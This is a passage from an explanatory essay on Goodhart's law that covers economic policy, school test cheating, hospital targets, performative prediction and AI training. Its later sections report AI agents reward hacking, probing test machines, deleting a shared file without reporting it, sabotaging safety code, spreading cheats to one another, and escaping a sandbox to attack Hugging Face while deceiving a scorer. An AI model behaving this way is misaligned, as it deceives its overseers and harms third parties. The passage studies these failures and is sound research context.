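Economists at the time were estimating large statistical models of the economy and using them to simulate policies. This works only if the models' coefficients stay the same when policy changes. Lucas pointed out that the coefficients summarise decisions by households and firms. Those decisions depend on what people expect, and a new policy gives them reason to expect something different.

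One of his examples concerns inflation. Many models implied that a government could keep output permanently higher by accepting more of it. Lucas assumes that each firm sees the price of its own product but not the general price level. When its price rises, it can't tell whether people want more of its product or whether all prices are going up. It should expand only in the first case, so it compromises and expands a little. Output then depends on how far inflation differs from what firms expected:

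output above trend = θβ × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

β is how strongly firms respond when they are sure that demand for their product has risen, and θ is the share of an unexpected price rise that they attribute to such a rise in demand. Suppose θβ is 0.5 and inflation has averaged 2 per cent for years. In the data, output will be half a per cent higher for each extra point of inflation. If a government then raised inflation to 6 per cent, output would at first be 2 per cent above trend, but it would return to trend once firms expected 6 per cent. A government relying on the earlier data might wrongly conclude that the gain would last.

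The equation also suggests which relations survive a change in policy. Lucas expected β to be fairly stable because it reflects technology and tastes, such as how easily firms can store goods and how willing people are to work more now and less later. Expected inflation changes with policy, and so does θ. If the prices of individual products and the general price level are equally variable, θ is one half. If policy triples the variance of the general level, θ falls to a quarter, because firms learn that most price rises are only inflation. Relations in physics and biology, such as the one between hand-washing and infection, should be safer still because they don't depend on expectations about policy. Tastes may be less stable than Lucas assumed if Nguyen is right that measures can change what people value.

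Lucas thought economists could predict how people would respond to a policy that followed a fixed and widely understood rule, and he accepted that the models forecast the next few quarters well. The response to a policy can be larger than past estimates suggest. Economists had estimated the effect of an investment tax credit by assuming that firms would regard it as permanent. If the credit were available only about one year in six, firms would hurry to invest while it lasted. Lucas calculated that its effect would then be about 4.5 times as large, or probably somewhat less with realistic delays.

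### Cheating in Chicago's schools

Some teachers in Chicago misreported their pupils' test answers, unlike Lucas's firms, which change their plans but report their prices honestly. In 1996 new leaders of the city's public schools made standardised tests much more important, especially for low-achieving pupils. Poor results could put a school on probation or make a pupil repeat a year.

*Rotten Apples* (Jacob and Levitt, 2003) examined every answer that Chicago pupils in grades 3 to 8 gave on the main test from 1993 to 2000. It looked for classes with two signs of cheating by teachers or administrators. One was an unusually large rise in scores followed by a small rise or a fall the next year, as one would expect if the pupils hadn't learned anything extra. The other was a suspicious pattern of answers, such as many pupils giving identical answers to a run of consecutive questions, or getting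 the hard questions right and the easy ones wrong.

Either sign can occur without cheating, but the two seldom occur together in honest classes. The number of classes that cheated can therefore be estimated by counting those that show both signs and subtracting the number expected by chance. By this method, Jacob and Levitt estimate that cheating occurred in 4 to 5 per cent of classes a year. They consider this a minimum because the method misses subtler cheating, such as allowing extra time. After 1996 cheating rose sharply in low-achieving classes but not in others. It was rarer in classes that combined two grades, where the teacher had to handle two different exams at once.

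The school district then invited them to test the method. They chose about 120 classes to sit another version of the test a few weeks after the first, supervised by specially trained staff (Jacob and Levitt, *Catching Cheating Teachers*, 2002). Scores fell sharply in the classes they suspected. Classes with large gains but ordinary answers kept almost all of their gains, and randomly chosen classes kept theirs too. The district opened investigations into 29 classes. The two economists knew of only one case in the previous decade in which it had disciplined anyone for this kind of cheating.

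A teacher who changes pupils' answers commits fraud, and a retest can expose it, much as a recount can expose a false count. A retest can't expose a teacher who honestly drills pupils on the sorts of question in the test, because the second version has the same sorts of question. Jacob and Levitt cite research in which much of the gain in scores under high-stakes testing did not carry over to other tests of the same skills. That is closer to proxy failure, and detecting it requires a different test.

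### Waiting times in English hospitals

England's National Health Service set limits on how long patients could wait for planned treatment, published hospital ratings and threatened managers of poorly performing hospitals with severe sanctions. According to the Office of Health Economics article *You Don't Always Get What You Want*, the maximum wait fell from 18 months in 2000 to 6 months in 2005 and 18 weeks in 2008.

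Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, called the English NHS's system of targets "targets and terror". They argue that it rested on the assumptions that the measured part of health care could stand for the whole and that gaming didn't matter. At Bristol Eye Hospital, staff met the target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Incident reports linked the delays to loss of vision in 25 patients over two years. *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* adds that a hospital that reports success may have genuinely improved, may have met the target at the expense of unmeasured care, may have met it in a way that defeats its purpose, or may have reported false figures. Neither the government nor the public can tell which from the reported figures.

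Scotland had a similar health service but did not adopt the regime, so comparing it with England helps show whether waits really fell. *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) compared changes in the share of patients who had waited more than 6, 9 and 12 months in the two countries. The estimates differed between published and unpublished data, but both showed long waits becoming less common in England relative to Scotland. This makes it less likely that the improvement existed only in the official statistics, though hospitals supplied the unpublished figures as well. A later study by the same researchers, *Incentives and targets in hospital care* (2010), found no apparent decline in other aspects of care. This doesn't contradict Bevan and Hood's finding, because a national comparison could easily miss harm at one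 eye hospital.

*Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) reports that every country in the United Kingdom wanted ambulances to reach 75 per cent of the most urgent calls within eight minutes. The target counted towards a public ranking only in England, and only England met it. This is good evidence that pressure from sanctions changes reported performance, but weaker evidence that it helps patients, because pressure also gives people a reason to misreport response times.

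Patients want shorter waits for their own sake, so an English hospital that honestly cut its waiting times achieved part of the target's purpose. The test scores in Chicago mattered mainly as a sign that children had learned something. Propper and colleagues suggest that targets may work where people broadly agree that performance has to improve, and long waits were an obvious case. Cheating was also easier in Chicago, where a teacher could raise a whole class's scores alone by changing the answer sheets. In England, patients whose waits were removed from the records would still know that they hadn't had their operations.

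But the researchers asked different questions, so the contrast is less sharp than it looks. Jacob and Levitt counted cheats and did not try to measure whether testing improved learning overall. The honest classes that kept their large gains suggest that good teaching was also raising scores. Propper and colleagues measured waiting times and did not count the hospitals that gamed them.

### When a prediction changes the outcome

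Computer scientists have generalised Lucas's problem. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. If a navigation app forecasts a delay, for instance, some drivers will take another road, and the delay will be shorter than forecast.

Suppose a journey takes 60 minutes minus half the forecast. If the app forecasts 60 minutes, the journey takes 30. The company retrains the app on the new data, so it forecasts 30, and the journey takes 45. Further rounds of retraining give forecasts of 45, 37.5 and 41.25 minutes, eventually settling at 40, where the forecast matches the journey time. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable when retraining it on data produced by its own use would not change it. They prove that repeated retraining reaches such a point if predictions affect outcomes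 weakly enough. If each extra minute of forecast shortened the journey by a minute and a half, every correction would overshoot by more than the last.

A stable model can still be a bad one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a mathematical example in which retraining leads to the model with the largest possible average loss once people have responded. A company may also make its predictions more accurate by changing people, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) call steering in *Performative Prediction*, rather than by understanding them better, which they call learning.

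The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) warns against treating all this as Goodhart's law, because some predictions make themselves come true. If a bank refuses to lend to a firm because it predicts bankruptcy, the refusal may bankrupt the firm. Using the prediction then makes it more accurate, whereas Goodhart's law suggests it would become less accurate.

### Rewarding real improvement

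People who respond to a measure may actually get better at the thing it stands for. Designing a measure that encourages this requires knowing what causes what.

A hypothetical college finds from its records that students score 4 points higher on the final exam, on average, for each extra textbook they own. It starts awarding scholarships by exam scores predicted from the number of textbooks each applicant owns, so each applicant buys five more. The applicants may learn from reading the extra books, or the books may make no difference because the pattern arose from keen students both buying more books and working harder.

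| Average change per student | If books raise scores | If keenness explains both |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks owned | +5 | +5 |
| Predicted exam score | +20 | +20 |
| Actual exam score | +20 | 0 |

The college's old records would look the same whether or not owning textbooks raises scores, so they can't show whether the scholarship will improve learning or waste the applicants' money. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, prove more generally that any procedure for designing a scoring rule that encourages improvement must solve a non-trivial problem of causal inference. In the college's case, a procedure that could reliably determine whether to reward textbook ownership would also reveal whether owning textbooks raises scores. The college could test this by giving books to randomly chosen students.

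Even if the college knows that the books help, prediction isn't simple, because the rule changes both what students own and how well they do. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) develops a learning method that accounts for both changes.

The college might give up on improving anyone and aim only for accurate predictions. If keenness explains both, its first predictions will be 20 points too high. Retraining would correct this by subtracting 20 points from every prediction, and the model would then be performatively stable. Applicants would keep buying five useless books each, because anyone who stopped would lose 20 points of predicted score.

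*Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) explores a way to make the correction in advance. It considers a model trained on honest data about people who did not know that anyone would use the data to judge them. Later applicants do know, and can alter their data at a known cost. When this cost rises with the square of the alteration, people alter their data in proportion to the weight the model gives it, so the overestimate grows with the square of the weight. If the college counted each book as 2 points instead of 4, each applicant would buy 2.5 extra books, and the predictions would be only 5 points too high.

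Their remedy is to test each weight on the honest data after adding the manipulation that weight would provoke. The college would try a weight of 4 on records with five extra books per student, try a weight of 2 on records with 2.5 extra, and keep whichever weight predicted best. This requires a good estimate of what manipulation costs, which an organisation may not have until people start manipulating. The remedy also does not prevent the waste.

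### Two studies of programmers

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a software company told its engineers to double their productivity within a year by using AI. The measure was the number of merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, and merging it makes the change part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer merged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

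The easiest way to game this measure would be to split each change into several small ones. But the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and very small ones became less common. The measure also began to rise when each developer started using AI, and changed little when the order went out. He et al. take this as evidence against gaming. The evidence from size is weaker than it would once have been, because AI agents tend to write longer code for the same job, so half of a change written by AI might be longer than a whole change written by a person.

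A second measure showed a problem that the first had missed. The number of pull requests roughly tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by only half. The share reviewed by a human fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that received a human reviewer's comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not increase, which is reassuring, but developers reverse a change only after someone notices a fault, and people were now reviewing a smaller share of the changes.

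Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, used a series of measures to study more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. The table shows output after adopting all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, as a multiple of what it would have been without them.

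| Measure | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 |

A manager who counted lines of code would report a seventeenfold improvement, while one who counted releases would report an improvement of 30 per cent. Demirer and colleagues think the gains shrink because people still do much of the later work, such as reviewing code and preparing it for release. The gains may shrink further when software reaches its users. Apple's App Store gained 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025 and about 100,000 in April 2026. Yet the total ratings new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly the same from 2024 to 2025, and the share with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79 to 86 per cent during 2025. The extra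 apps may be poor, or people may not have time to discover them.

Neither study can show whether setting a target caused proxy failure. The company set a target, but He and colleagues had no measure of what the extra code was worth to its customers. Every developer received the order on the same day, so the researchers couldn't separate its effect from that of better AI models or other company-wide changes. Demirer and colleagues had measures closer to what users want, but they studied the adoption of tools, not an order to produce more commits. Commits on GitHub rose far more than releases without any such order, so a similar gap at the company would not have shown that the target caused it. To test the target's effect, a company would have to give similar teams the same AI tools, set a pull-request target for a randomly chosen half of them, and compare how useful customers found the software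 from each half.

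## AI training and benchmarks

AI developers can run controlled tests of Goodhart's law that would be hard to arrange in a company. They can optimise one model for a measure, increase the pressure step by step, and see what happens to the target, provided they can measure the target too.

In AI training, the measure is the reward. A developer who wants helpful answers can't write down everything that makes an answer helpful, so developers often rely on people's preferences. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) sets out the usual steps:

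1. The model writes several answers to each of many prompts.
2. People say which answers they prefer.
3. Developers train a second program, the reward model, to predict these preferences.
4. They train the first model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

The reward model is therefore a proxy for people's ratings, which are a proxy for what people want. Optimising it can work very well. In a 2022 experiment, a model with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) was trained this way, and raters preferred its answers to those of a model with 175 billion parameters that had not been.

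An example adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows that too much pressure can undo the gain. A model can give a good, a mediocre or a bad answer to a question. People would accept the good answer 90 per cent of the time, the mediocre one 60 per cent and the bad one 40 per cent. The reward model scores the good answer at 0.58 and the mediocre one at 0.40, but it overrates the bad one at 0.64. Training multiplies each answer's probability by e^(pressure × reward), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

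| Pressure | Good answer | Mediocre answer | Bad answer | Answers people would accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% | 49% | 2% | 74% |
| 10 | 81% | 13% | 6% | 83% |
| 50 | 55% | 0% | 45% | 67% |
| 100 | 6% | 0% | 94% | 43% |

At first the good answer mainly replaces the mediocre one, because the bad answer is too rare to matter. With more optimisation, the bad answer comes to dominate because its reward is slightly higher. Anyone who had checked the reward model before training would probably have trusted it, since it correctly ranked the good answer above the mediocre one, and those two made up 98 per cent of the output.

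### The rise and fall of the gold score

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, because collecting human ratings at every step would have cost too much. They called this the gold model and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these comparisons to train smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded the gold score.

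They did this in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. They expressed the amount of optimisation as a distance d, the square root of a standard measure of how far the model's behaviour has moved. For best-of-n sampling, d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing from 1,000 answers gives a distance of 2.4 and choosing from 60,000 gives 3.2. The gain in gold score followed these curves:

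- best-of-n sampling: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

In both, α and β are numbers estimated from the data, and a larger β means that the proxy's errors lower the gold score more. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β, while the proxy score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose this curve using results for up to 1,000 answers and then tested it on up to 60,000, so it could easily have failed the test.

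Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so they could withstand more optimisation. More training data also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The gold score peaked at almost the same distance for a language model with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion, so greater capability did not noticeably bring the peak forward, though only these two sizes were tested. Penalising the model for moving away from its original behaviour had much the same effect as stopping early.

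Regressional failure with independent, normally distributed errors can't explain the fall, because the gold score would then keep rising. Gao and colleagues think extremal failure is mainly responsible. For instance, if longer answers are always better in the proxy's training data, the proxy learns to reward length and keeps rewarding it even when answers are far too long.

However, the gold model is only a stand-in for human judgement. It had the same basic design as the proxies and may have shared some of their errors, which would make the proxies look better than they are. The experiment also leaves out the gap between how people rate an answer and what they want. As an example of this gap, Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. They also thought their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy, and warned that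 the curves might not hold for stronger models.

The safe amount of optimisation pressure depends on how much developers know about people's preferences. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive this from a simple mathematical model in which the true values of answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, and the best of 2M answers is on average at most about σ√(2 ln 2M) better than a typical one. An AI model that moves a distance d can't gain more than σ√2 × d, however many comparisons it is trained on. Both limits apply to the true gain, so once d² exceeds about ln 2M, extra pressure cannot raise the maximum gain and may well do harm.

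Because of the logarithm, extra data helps much less than one might hope. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(ln M) by only 40 per cent. Aouad and colleagues, who also used an AI model's score as the target, tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of up to 4 billion. The highest gold score grew about as slowly as predicted. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on ln M fitted about as well as one based on √(ln M), so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth.

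The same rise and fall occurs without a reward model trained on preferences. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model answering medical questions was rewarded for meeting the criteria in a rubric. Its gold score on a different set of medical questions peaked at 31.2 per cent after about 240 steps, then fell to about 28 per cent by step 600, while its proxy score rose to 72 per cent. On science questions, the gold score fell by 22 percentage points from its peak. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), also reports the same pattern in methods that train a model directly on preferences.

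### Reward hacking in current models

Newer AI systems often work as agents that write code and operate computers, so they can interfere with the test as well as with their own answers. In reward hacking, a system earns reward in a way its designers did not intend. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 computer environments and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent has to free up space in storage shared by several teams. One agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and didn't report it.

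| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, so small differences in the table could be due to chance. The gap between top and bottom is too large for that. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so that they don't end up in training data. It pays for these tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

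Cheating rates vary greatly with the task. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 computer-hacking exercises that required finding a hidden piece of text. The models passed 41.5 per cent of the time, but only 26.1 per cent of the time without cheating. Cheating included looking up published solutions. A prompt that listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure cut the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent. The remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the computers that ran the test, and four models cheated more with the prompt than without it.

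An earlier audit by NIST, the American standards agency, had found cheating in only 0.3 per cent of the logs from a well-known set of such exercises. NIST cautions that its tool may have missed cases. Britain's AI Security Institute also calls its results lower bounds, because it relies on an AI monitor to read what the models did. All five frontier models it tested cheated and, when asked afterwards, called the behaviour wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. To make detection more reliable, *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in the tasks so that a program can tell whether an agent has used one, though this works only for the planted shortcuts.

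Learning to cheat can also affect a model's behaviour elsewhere. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real programming tasks where such cheating was possible. Once it had learned to cheat, it also behaved worse in tests unrelated to passing programming tasks. When asked to help with code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time. When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated, but its other bad behaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. The reward was the same either way, so the harm depended partly on whether the model had learned that it was breaking a rule.

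Cheating can spread between AI agents without further training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, which could see one another's work. In one experiment, 33 per cent of agents cheated before seeing any teammate's work, compared with 94 per cent of those that had seen an accepted cheat. Rejecting a cheat gave limited protection, and 34 per cent of agents cheated even after an AI reviewer had turned one down. Cheating also carried over to a new problem where the agents could see no earlier work, at a rate of 70 per cent among those that had previously seen an accepted cheat and 32 per cent among those that had not.

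Something similar happened outside the laboratory in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. One agent acknowledged in its written reasoning that the attack was outside the intended scope, then continued, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Gao and colleagues had expected stronger models to show adversarial failure as well as the other kinds, and this appears to be an example.

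### Narrower tasks or better measures?

The economist Daron Acemoglu quotes that reasoning in *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter* (2026). Several heads of AI companies responded to the incidents by calling for slower progress, because AI may become very powerful and badly misaligned. Acemoglu attributes the problem to training rather than to the models' power. He thinks developers produce a "distorted intelligence" by training models relentlessly on narrow metrics, such as user approval, completed tasks and benchmark scores. Each round of training for a specific task also changes the whole model, and he suspects this harms its behaviour in other areas, though he admits nobody can be sure. He recommends simpler metrics that are harder to game, and systems confined to a clearly defined field such as legal work.

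The Anthropic experiment supports part of his diagnosis, since training on one kind of task damaged behaviour on others. Gray Swan's results are harder to reconcile with it. The models in its table are all general-purpose systems, yet their cheating rates range from under 1 per cent to over 60 per cent. Training one model for many tasks evidently doesn't have to produce frequent cheating.

Training a model in a narrow field does not protect against Goodhart's law if the reward is poor. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model trained for legal reasoning lost 43 percentage points of accuracy on 320 questions kept out of its training. It got 141 questions wrong that it had answered correctly before, and corrected only 4 of its earlier errors. Its answers grew by 86 words on average and contained more citations and legal jargon, and a score for how lawyerly they looked rose from 0.84 to 0.98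 out of 1.

Simpler metrics may also be easier to game, because they leave more out, and in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, optimisation sacrifices whatever the metric omits. A few metrics are both simple and hard to game, such as whether a computer accepts a formal proof, but most legal and medical tasks have no comparable metric. Acemoglu's proposal is stronger as a way to limit damage. A system that can only draft contracts can't break into another company's servers, even if its developers chose its reward badly.

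Many AI researchers try to improve the measure instead. Some average several reward models, which helps only where the models make different errors. Others collect new human ratings during training, so that the next reward model learns from the kind of answers the system now gives. Gao and colleagues calculated that if developers split the same total distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, the gold score would be higher by βd ln k, assuming that α and β don't change between rounds. The gain comes entirely from the β term, which they associate mainly with extremal failure, and regressional failure does not shrink.

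### Benchmarks as scientific instruments

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. Benchmarks have greatly influenced the field. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) recounts how a 1987 speech-recognition benchmark, on which advanced AI did no better than simple statistics, helped cause a long decline in funding. In 2012, a neural network's win on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, started the current AI boom.

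The older benchmarks stayed surprisingly reliable despite repeated use. The theory of holdouts suggests that they should become less reliable, because researchers test model after model on the same questions and build on whatever scores best, much like the analyst in Dwork and colleagues' simulation. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new pictures by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Existing models were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new pictures, but their ranking stayed much the same. An improvement of one point on the old pictures corresponded to more than one point on the new ones. If repeated testing had mainly rewarded luck, the improvements should have shrunk, so the researchers concluded that the new pictures were probably a little harder.

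Roelofs and colleagues also studied more than 100 competitions on Kaggle, a website where programmers compete to make the best predictions. Contestants could check their progress repeatedly against one set of data, but their final ranking depended on a second set that the organisers used only once. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019) found little sign that the repeated checks had inflated contestants' scores on the first set.

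Computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who helped prove the theorem on the limits of reusing data, calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", according to Quanta Magazine. In his 2026 book on benchmarks, he argues that their rankings are more dependable than their scores. An error that affects all models equally, such as every model losing 12 points on new pictures, doesn't change their ranking.

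This protection weakens when errors differ between models. Modern language models learn from much of the internet, including many benchmark questions and their answers. If one developer removes these from its training data and another doesn't, the second developer's model may rank higher without being better. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) cites a review of 55 studies which concluded that no method of detecting such contamination of training data works consistently.

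SWE-bench Verified is a set of real programming problems that developers widely used to advertise new models. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it. Models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. OpenAI had also examined 138 problems that a strong model had repeatedly failed, and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4 per cent of them. Some tests rejected solutions that worked. Having benchmark solutions in the training data (contamination) raises a model's score, while faulty tests lower it, so the score could overstate or understate the model's ability. On SWE-bench Pro, which uses code that is not public, leading models at first scored about 23 per cent, compared with over 70 per cent for similar models on the older benchmark. Contamination explains only part of this gap, because the new problems were also longer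 and harder.

Selective reporting can distort a ranking even if nobody has seen the questions. On Chatbot Arena, people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Some companies privately tested many versions of a model there and published only the best result. Because of the optimizer's curse, a company that tests ten equally good versions will usually outrank a competitor that tests only one version of the same quality.

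Landgrebe and Smith consider general intelligence in AI mathematically impossible, and they think these faults undermine the main evidence that AI is developing it. The faults make a benchmark score alone weak evidence of ability, but a model may still have the ability being tested. Some evidence of AI's ability, such as its solutions to open problems in mathematics, doesn't depend on benchmarks.

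Even if its questions are kept secret and its results are reported honestly, a benchmark may not test the ability it is named after. A mathematics test written as short stories also tests reading. For *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models. Many of the benchmarks claimed to measure something like reasoning or harmlessness without defining it clearly, and only 16 per cent used statistical tests to compare models. Since the 1950s, psychologists have expected better evidence of construct validity, the extent to which a test measures what it claims to measure.

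### AI agents that optimise safety benchmarks

If benchmarks are this imperfect, optimising them could easily produce models that only look safe. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* by having AI agents research ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception, flattery and reward hacking. For each kind, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, tried them and shared the results.

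For each behaviour, the agents tried to raise a combined score on three to five benchmarks. The researchers calculated how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score a method had closed on each benchmark, then took the geometric mean (the nth root of the product of n fractions). A method that closes 90 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third has an ordinary average of 60 per cent but a geometric mean of zero, so an agent can't make up for failure on one benchmark with success on the others.

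Chen and colleagues also kept the test questions from the agents and had an AI monitor check the agents' code before it ran. The agents had to describe each method in a short paper before seeing its results, much as in preregistration. Methods that clearly damaged a model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions did not count.

According to Anthropic, where two of the three researchers worked, the agents closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap on the benchmarks they were optimising. These figures are somewhat inflated because each comes from the best of many methods, typically about 150. The same problem affects the comparison with 28 human researchers, whose ideas did worse. The humans also had no chance to revise their ideas after seeing results.

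The gains carried over to measures the agents had not optimised. For each of the ten behaviours, Chen and colleagues hid one benchmark from the agents, and the method with the highest combined score beat the original model on all ten. They then used the hidden benchmark to choose one of the leading methods for each behaviour, and tested it with Petri, a program that puts a model through simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The trained models did better than the originals in almost every comparison. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

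The variety of benchmarks seems to have been essential. When the agents optimised only one benchmark for a behaviour, the improvement didn't carry over. The jailbreak benchmarks, for example, disguise harmful requests as role play, in altered wording, or with a string of text that confuses the model. A model that learned to recognise one disguise would still fail on the others, so refusing the request itself is a more reliable way to raise the combined score.

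The agents cheated in 39 of about 1,600 runs (2.4 per cent), and Chen and colleagues excluded those runs. Some agents built training data that imitated the benchmarks. Others deliberately exploited regressional failure by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope that random variation would raise its score. Anthropic thinks its monitor caught most of the cheating because the model still tends to reveal such plans in its written reasoning, but warns that future models may not.

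Petri is also only a proxy for how a model behaves with real users, and nobody tested whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks. In another experiment, agents spent a week improving two larger models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters, on ten kinds of behaviour at once. The models' Petri scores also rose, but this time the agents were optimising those scores directly, so Petri could no longer serve as an independent check.

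## The argument that the limit is inherent, premise by premise

The researchers could replace Petri with a new independent check, but optimising that one would create the need for another. The argument that Goodhart's law sets an inherent limit on science generalises from cases like this:

1. Science reaches its target, the truth, only through measures.
2. It selects hypotheses, methods and people by their scores on those measures.
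3. Strong selection on an imperfect measure separates the measure from the target.
4. Nobody can know beforehand at what point this becomes harmful.

Therefore, proxy failure is a permanent limit on science.

The premises give much more direct support to the claim that some proxy failure will always occur than to the claim that such failure will stop science from getting closer to the truth. The stronger claim also requires that scientists be unable to notice and correct the harm.

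### Science reaches its target only through measures

John and colleagues give three reasons why people with a complex goal can hardly do without proxies. First, people often can't observe the goal. Hanoi could not continuously count its rats, and even a perfect count would not have shown which rat-catcher deserved the money. Second, they can't foresee every consequence of what they reward, so a proxy that works today may fail in circumstances nobody imagined. Third, they have to choose between options, and anyone who ranks options consistently is in effect giving each one a single score, however much information goes into it.

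The problems of observation and prediction affect science. The arrhythmia trial counted deaths, which is about as close to the target as a measure can get, but only among roughly 1,500 people. Doctors wanted to know about everyone they would treat later. A general claim covers cases that nobody has examined, so the evidence for it is a proxy even if every observation is perfect.

The need to choose affects science less than it affects practical decisions. A committee with one job to offer has to rank the candidates, and a doctor has to pick a treatment, but a scientist can keep considering three hypotheses and report that there isn't yet enough evidence to choose between them. Much of the pressure to reduce evidence to a single score therefore comes from decisions about jobs, money and treatments, and scientists can relieve some of it without giving up measurement.

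Mathematics is partly an exception. If a computer checks a formal proof and accepts it, the theorem follows from the axioms, whether the proof was the first attempt or the best of a billion. There is still a small risk that the checking program has a bug that a strong enough search would find, or that the formal statement doesn't express what mathematicians meant. But the premise holds for the empirical sciences.

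### Science selects by scores

Measuring something is different from selecting by it. A chemist who judges a compound's purity by its melting point is using a proxy, since impurities usually make a solid melt at a lower temperature and over a wider range. If she checks one batch, she does almost no selecting. If she makes 10,000 batches and keeps the one with the sharpest melting point, some of that batch's lead over the others will be measurement error. Much everyday science is like checking one batch, and the argument doesn't apply to it.

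*Proxies, heuristics, and goal alignment* (2024), a commentary on John and colleagues' paper, raises a related objection: people rely on proxies whenever they use a heuristic, or rule of thumb, yet feedback doesn't make heuristics fail. It suggests this may be because people who use a successful heuristic share the goals of the people they judge by it. For example, a traveller who picks the restaurant with the most local customers will probably eat well, because the locals want good food too. The rule would stop working if restaurants paid locals to sit at the tables.

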